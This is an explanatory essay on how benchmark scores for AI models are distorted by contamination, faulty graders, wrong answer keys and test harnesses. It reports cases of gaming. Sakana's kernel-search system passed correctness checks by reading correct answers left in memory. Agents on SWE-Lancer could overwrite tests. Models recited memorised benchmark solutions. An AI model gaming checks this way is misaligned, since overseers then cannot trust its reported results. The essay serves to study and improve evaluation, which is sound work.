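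In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

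| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for things the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one case, the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. A model could solve the problem and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three fixes even though the task described only one of the bugs.

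OpenAI picked the 138 problems because a strong model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 83.6%, assuming the other problems are sound.

These flaws also help to reveal contamination, because a model can most easily pass a test that requires a name the task doesn't mention if its training data included the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option called `edit_only` in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1.

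OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. For every problem in the benchmark, it used GPT-5 to prompt three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it, with GPT-5 free to change its approach between turns. Another model rated how much each reply revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5's prompts had given away too much of the answer. People reviewed the strongest examples. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

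Gemini's is the most convincing of the published examples. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the description and the exact fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 also gave the exact fix for one task, but its prompt included a hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The fix is two lines that check for a missing username or password, and a good programmer might guess them from the hint. Claude quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word. But the fix for that task deletes those lines, so they were in the project's public code before anyone fixed the bug. Claude's answer proves that it had learned the old code, but not that it had learned the fix.

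I think the audit establishes that models had seen at least some of the tasks, but not how much this affected their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recite the fix for, so the formula has no value for c. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but not by how much. Its conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark therefore goes further than the evidence it published. The 31 nearly impossible tasks give some idea of how large the effect could be. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. But some of GPT-5.2's solutions may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

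OpenAI wasn't an outside checker either, since it had helped create the benchmark and was auditing its competitors' models along with its own. But it started with evidence against its own model and published the prompts so others could try them. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, also rate the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. That is about 470 of the 500 problems. Even if all its failures were among the 82 flawed problems, it solved about 50 of those. Either it had memorised some of the fixes, or it was very good at guessing what the original programmers had done, or the flaws were less serious than the engineers thought. Anthropic checked for memorisation by removing the problems whose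 solutions looked memorised. *Section 6*, from the same notes, reports that the model's improvement held however strictly Anthropic set the filter. This is good evidence that recitation doesn't explain the 13-point gain. But Anthropic ran the check itself, and a filter that looks for copied text can miss a solution that the model memorised only in outline.

### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

Reinforcement learning usually improves a model's mathematics by rewarding correct answers. In early 2025 several research groups reported that Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved even when trained on a single example or when its own confidence was the reward. One group rewarded answers at random, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still went up. The same methods did little for Meta's Llama models.

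Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brings out its ability, or it might have memorised the test. To find out, they gave models the first part of each problem and had them continue it. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5 reproduced the rest of the problem exactly (whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama generated a different problem from the same words.

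The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after reading the first 60%:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

AMC and AIME are American school math competitions. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and its ability to fill in the missing text of a problem disappears for tests written after that. Comparing this ability across dates is much better than comparing scores, because it doesn't matter whether the 2025 problems were harder to solve. When shown only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench.

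Wu and colleagues then built a test that Qwen2.5 could not have seen, using a program that combines random numbers and operations into calculations of up to 20 steps. Qwen2.5 improved steadily when they trained it on these calculations with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance.

They also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. The training method discourages any single update from changing a word's probability by more than 20%. A word with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it up about as often as down. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit takes effect, and on average the word becomes more likely. Memorised answers consist largely of such high-probability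 words, so even random rewards make those answers more likely.

Some of the reported gains in mathematics came largely from the model getting used to the standard chat format. Qwen2.5's base model had not learned this format and does much worse when the tester wraps questions in it. Training mostly returned its score to what it had been without the format.

The recitation results leave little doubt that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500. The evidence that this caused the gains from random rewards is weaker, because the new test was not only unseen but also a different task. It used long calculations instead of competition problems, and because the answers have many decimal places, Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close answers. The group behind the random-reward experiment thought the training brings out Qwen's tendency to reason in computer code. Newly written competition problems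 would be a fairer test of the two explanations. The results do undermine the claim that a training method works in general when the evidence comes from one family of models and a test it had memorised. They don't show that Qwen2.5 was bad at mathematics, since with correct rewards it learned the new calculations better than Llama did.

### How large the effect is

To measure the effect of a leak, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) created one in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, the 5,000-problem set from which MATH-500 comes. Up to ten copies made hardly any difference, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Scores fell to almost zero when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, so the models had memorized the text without learning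 the mathematics. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, though even the largest had only 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used larger models and questions that nobody could answer by reasoning. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an invented fact. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on each half of the facts, and compared their scores on the same tasks. Models that had not seen the relevant fact scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The experiment cleanly measures how much memory alone can add, but its results can't be used to correct scores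 on real benchmarks, where a good model could have worked out many of the answers it had seen.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to imitate a realistic leak. They mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 puzzles from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, into 10,000 ordinary training examples. This matched the rate at which they had found equivalents of MBPP questions in Olmo's data. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher than cleanly trained ones on the other 125 puzzles, none of which had copies in the training data. For Olmo, part of the gap came from the cleanly trained model getting worse. The formula above doesn't account for this kind of gain, because it is based on the assumption that a leak doesn't change the score on unseen questions.

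It is debatable whether such a gain counts as contamination, since we would normally call getting better at a type of puzzle through practice learning. The researchers call the gain shallow because the models mostly didn't improve on a related test of detective stories, but Olmo scored close to chance on that test anyway. The effect also varied between benchmarks. In a separate experiment, rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered the score by more than eight points.

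Xiao and Cheng tested whether 47 public models had already seen the questions in four common benchmarks, including GSM8k, by comparing their results on the original questions and on paraphrases. A model that had memorised the originals should do unusually well on them. The models ranked in almost the same order on both versions, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear advantage on the original wording, the largest being 16 points for a Qwen model on GSM8k. The method does detect serious leaks, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8k test fell 17 places.

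This is the strongest evidence so far that contamination matters less than people fear, but it has limits. The 47 models date from the era of Llama 3 or earlier and include none of the reasoning models that now lead the rankings. A developer who trained on paraphrases could escape detection. And because the method compares models with each other, it can't detect a leak that helped all of them equally. As with Hardt's image benchmarks, the models' ranking is more trustworthy than their scores, which such a leak would inflate.

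## Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Even a model that has never seen a test can get the wrong score on it, because a grader can reject correct work or accept wrong work. A wrong answer key can cause both errors on the same question. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The question asks for a biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, that could affect a population's growth. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer as the answer, but the right answer is a sudden drop in the animals' food supply.

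Suppose a model really solves a share t of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones. Then

observed score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

If a test marks 10% of correct answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers correct, a model that solves half the tasks still scores 50%, because the errors cancel out. A model that solves 90% scores only 82%, and one that solves 20% scores 26%, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56. Even a perfect model would score only 90%.

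Grading errors don't always affect every model equally, and when they don't, they can change the ranking. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, up to 5% of the questions in GSM8k, a school arithmetic test, are faulty. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second among the models compared once the faulty questions were dealt with. A few faulty questions can decide the ranking when most models answer nearly everything correctly.

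### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

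The audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, tests and models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored the project's code, ran the tests and looked at how models had failed, repeating this several times for each task before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before they could consult the filter's analysis.

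| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 | Share with tests that check too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

Tests that check too little let incomplete work pass. The other faults mostly make correct work fail. The tests may demand details that the instructions never mention, or the instructions may omit a requirement or mislead the model. According to OpenAI, these problems arise because programmers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees.

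Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit counts them all as sound. Because the filter relied partly on models' failures, it was probably better at finding overly strict tests than overly lenient ones. The true number of lenient tests could easily be higher.

OpenAI has a stake in how coding models are ranked, but someone outside the company reached a similar result. The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which began the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, describes that person's audit of the whole benchmark. The auditor found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and reported the problem to the benchmark's makers, but got no reply. That range doesn't count lenient tests. OpenAI's two reviews give about 23% and 25% when lenient tests are excluded, which is near the top of the auditor's range or just above it.

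If 30% of the tasks are broken, the 80.3% score breaks down as follows:

80.3 = 0.7 × pass rate on sound tasks + 0.3 × pass rate on broken tasks

Passing every sound task would give the model 70 points, so at least 10.3 of its 80.3 points, or about 75 tasks, must come from broken tasks. That means it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. If it passed all of them, it earned 50.3 of the 70 points for sound tasks, or about 72%. Its pass rate on sound tasks is therefore between 72% and 100%. Using the agents' or the engineers' count instead of 30% only changes the lower limit to 73% or 70%, respectively.

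By the engineers' count in the table, at least 14.4 points came from broken tasks, and lenient tests can explain at most 9.4 of them. At least 5 points, or about 37 tasks (about 26 by the agents' count), must come from tasks with the other faults, which should have made a correct program fail. A model may still have passed these tasks by guessing the function name that a test required, or by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

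### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

A grader that accepts wrong work does far more damage when a system can try repeatedly and keep whatever scores best. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", which used language models to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that neural networks depend on to run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard software library, according to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

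The speed-ups in the technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), were more modest. The system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Only certain operations ran 50 or more times faster.

The grader compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's on random inputs, then timed the kernel. The speed-up was PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's. The system took the fastest kernels that passed, showed them to the language models as examples, and asked for better ones. This works well if the correctness check is sound. Otherwise, the search will tend to find kernels that exploit its flaws, because a kernel that skips the calculation is faster than any kernel that does it.

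KernelBench had a flaw that left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a kernel could find them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an extreme case in which the kernel does nothing and the grader reads its "output" from memory that still holds the right answer. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues, who write that they checked their best kernels for such tricks, still missed some.

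Outsiders could find the error because Sakana had published the kernels. The Twitter user @main_horse tested them and helped identify the problem, and others could not reproduce the claimed speeds. By 24 February, four days after the date on the report, Sakana had admitted that the system had found a way around the correctness check. The company apologised and promised to revise the paper.

Sakana's public statement says this happened "in a number of cases", while the revised report says "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage can make the headline figure unreliable, since kernels that skip the work end up among the fastest. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha's preliminary estimate that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That is 1.1 to 2 times as fast, which is close to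 the median in the original report and far below 100 times.

Besides the memory problem, KernelBench changed the numbers it fed to a kernel but not the size of the tables they came in or how the computer stored them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) re-examined Sakana's kernels and found that this limited testing had inflated the share counted as correct by 31 percentage points. They also explain how random inputs can fail to test anything. ReLU, a common operation, turns every negative number into zero, so if all the inputs are negative, a kernel that always outputs zero will pass.

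Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduced a stricter benchmark and gave examples of kernels that pass the old check with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, the same range as the most impressive results in the first report.

Ha said the system had "cheated", but the measurement is equally wrong whether or not a model knows it is doing something it shouldn't. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, likewise says of loopholes in general that a test's validity depends on whether the solution goes against the evaluator's intent. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the instructions more faithfully.

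### How common faulty graders are

Zhu and colleagues also reviewed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps instead of answering a single question. In seven, the grader could misjudge whether the agent had succeeded. Seven, not all of them the same ones, had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. The errors varied a lot in size and direction:

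| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38% for an empty agent |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| WebArena, using websites | The grader accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
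| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The empty agent on τ-bench did better than a real agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. The SWE-Lancer result shows only that an agent could overwrite the tests, and is no evidence that any published score was achieved that way. Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading companies use or that had won academic prizes, so their figures may not apply to benchmarks in general.

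In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues published a much larger review, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics (where answers are usually numbers), 20.6% for agent tasks, and over 40% in medicine and in tests of AI safety.

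These rates are rough because the auditor also makes mistakes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 faults. An earlier Claude model, which could also read records of past attempts, found 14 of them. It reported 24 faults in those tasks, of which 58% clearly matched the maintainers' list. On a science benchmark, only 41% of the faults it reported matched a list made by other researchers. Some of the unmatched reports were real faults that the lists had missed, but the 25.7% probably includes many false alarms.

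Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. The increase is consistent with the tasks being unfair, but scores would also rise if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for faulty ones.

### Finding wrong keys by asking several models

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used a simpler method on MMLU, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer but the key had a different one. People then judged whether the models or the key was right.

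The experts found the key wrong in 63 of the 69 cases and could not settle the other six. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

One disputed question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because GDP measures what a country produces, and the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

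This method risks being circular. If agreement among models were enough to change a key, the benchmark would start to measure agreement with other models, and a new model would lose points for correct answers that the others had missed. Models learn from much the same text, so they can easily make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this for models that answer questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% by chance.

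Agreement is even less reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which all eight candidate answers from language models agreed. The unanimous answer was wrong 13 to 22% of the time on three common tests and 79% of the time on a much harder one. Answers counted as wrong if they didn't match the answer key, so some of these errors may be in the key.

Yue and Vance avoided the worst of this by using agreement only to decide which questions people should look at. Their best evidence is the 34 wrong keys already found by an earlier expert review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). For that review, Gema, Leang and colleagues had people recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. The other 29 wrong keys are new and somewhat less certain. Yue and Vance selected these questions because every model had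 rejected the key, and anyone who knows that may be inclined to side with the models.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a blind review of medical questions, which reduces this problem. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw 612 questions in random order, including 60 that every model had answered correctly, and did not know what any model had answered. It chose its own answer to each question before judging the answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then checked all 136 objections and upheld 125.

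The sample included 94 questions that all 12 models had missed and to which at least eight had given the same answer. The reviewers objected to the key in 59 of them. If the reviewers were right, treating the models' agreement as proof that the key was wrong would have been a mistake in about a third of cases. But the reviewers were also language models, and they could share the misconceptions of the models they were checking even when those models' answers were hidden from them.

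Agreement among models also misses most errors. Yue and Vance's comparison included 85 keys that the earlier expert review had corrected, and all 12 models agreed on a different answer from the faulty key for only 34 of them. On the other 51, the models disagreed among themselves or at least one chose the answer in the faulty key, perhaps because it had memorised that answer. These errors can change a ranking, whereas correcting the unanimous cases gives each model the same 61 extra correct answers, about 1.1 percentage points, and leaves their order unchanged.

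## One model, several scores: harness, computing budget and model version

Even when a model has not seen a test before and the answer key is correct, its score depends on the test conditions. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved over 25% of a mathematics benchmark, and four months later the benchmark's makers measured its score at about 10%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of puzzle games, and nobody has shown that any of these four scores is wrong.

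### Attempts, votes, tools and thinking time

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries. If it gets k independent attempts and any correct one counts, its chance of passing is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. If the model instead has to submit the answer that most of its five attempts agree on, and its mistakes always lead to the same wrong answer, it passes only 16% of the time. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a vote among five raises the chance to 68%.

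Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so extra attempts help less than the formula suggests. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have taken it to 96%, so Sol must fail many of them nearly every time. Comparing Astra's score after four attempts with Sol's after one would show a gap of 43 points, but the gap is 31 or 32 points when both models get the same number of attempts.

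Tools let a model calculate or search instead of working everything out in text. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes how Astra played a maze game when it could run its own code. Astra wrote a program to find its way, then another for combat and a third to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

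More thinking time usually raises both the score and the cost. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on it within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to François Chollet, who devised the test (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The tester also has to decide how to count missing answers. When ARC Prize ran the released version of o3 at high effort, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered tended to be the easier ones.

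### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3 on 20 December 2024, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, published a score of about 10% for the o3 that OpenAI had just released (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

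Epoch, quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, suggested three possible reasons why its score for o3 was lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, used more test-time compute, or run an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The model itself might also have changed.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems include the original 180, a model that solved those 45 and none of the others would still score about 16%.

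OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, that it had been adjusted for chat and other products, and that it did not offer the preview's level of computing. On hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the preview had scored 76% at its lower computing setting, and the released model scored 53% at medium effort. Some of that drop may be due to training data, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and did not train the released model on it directly.

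But the FrontierMath gap may have arisen without a change of model. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana. If that figure came from the same preview model under a tighter computing budget, the budget and harness alone could explain the fall from 25% to 10%. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. The company reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use Python, but it scored 11% in Epoch's own harness. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as saying of the difference, "We lack full insight into their methods."

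The computing budget and harness therefore seem the most likely main causes, but outsiders can't say how much each contributed without OpenAI's settings. Epoch AI publishes its own settings, including the full prompt, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can run Python, has a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and can submit one answer per problem.

### Who owned the FrontierMath questions

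OpenAI's funding of Epoch's math benchmark became public on the day the company announced o3. Epoch had added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped create the problems had not known about the funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would get its questions but not its solutions. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked OpenAI before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.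 The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was responsible for not telling them.

OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

No published evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. Its access also doesn't explain the drop by itself, since the company had the problems before both tests. But the access removed a way of ruling out contamination. Comparing a model's score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the rest is the natural check, but it can only detect a large effect. A model that solves 10% of such problems should get about five of the 50 right, but it would often get three or seven by chance. OpenAI also has the 50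 questions, so it could in principle pay people to solve them.

Epoch can test any company's model on the problems but can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Another group that doubted Epoch's 10% result would therefore have needed OpenAI's consent to repeat the test.

Neither of o3's scores is a good guide to current models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, or all but one of the tier's 41 private problems. Epoch had revised the benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of its problems, so both of o3's scores came from the version with those errors.

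### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra concerned the harness. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts a model into small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The model can take up to seven kinds of action and is not told the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 that ARC Prize guards more closely for its competition.

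A model gets credit for each level it completes according to how many actions it needed compared with a typical human player:

level score = (human's actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The scoring caps the reward for beating the human and gives later levels more weight. When the benchmark came out, the best commercial model scored 0.50%.

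*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper, says the official leaderboard gives every model the same short prompt and no tools because the organisation wants to measure how a model handles something nobody prepared it for. A harness can contain a lot of human preparation. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

It also hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. This is good evidence that a harness tailored to a few games may not help with others, but we can learn little from it about general features such as memory.

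### OpenAI's objection

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%, although it had finished a commercial Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to two features of the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

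OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because they match how people use its models.

This argument is strong because ARC Prize had concluded in its paper that the way models connected to the games was not holding them back, which was clearly no longer true for Sol. Chollet largely accepted the point in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He said that giving each company different settings might make comparisons less equal,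 but thought this was acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

The article's headline comparison, 38.3% for Sol against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was less sound because the two models had played different games with different harnesses. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the official leaderboard, which uses only hidden games.

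### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction for long games. ARC Prize published every result (the costs below are rounded to the nearest $100):

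| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every reasoning level. On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

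The 96.7% result suggests that retained reasoning is not the whole explanation. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, the harness had none to retain, so the gain must have come from how the harness handled the rest of the record.

Oddly, "none" scored twice as high as "low" in the Standard column. Perhaps a model that can't think privately writes more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the Standard harness does carry forward. That would support OpenAI's view that the Standard score depends heavily on what the model remembers, but ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

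OpenAI's launch table showed 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings. Readers who missed the footnote would have seen a rise of 92 points from Sol to Astra. With both models in the Standard harness, the rise was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made this correction and admitted that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. OpenAI already had a fairer figure for its older model, the 38.3% from July, though that came from the public games.

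TNW's headline was slightly overstated. The adapter supplied memory but no strategy for the games, and Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two settings. Most of the difference between that score and Astra's must come from the model, unless the semi-private games are far easier than the public ones.

### Which score answers which question

The adapter score is the relevant one for customers who use OpenAI's recommended settings. It is also the better measure of whether AI can learn these games as efficiently as people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago rather than relying only on a few written notes. At max effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

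A run that uses few actions can still be expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, if it covered all 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

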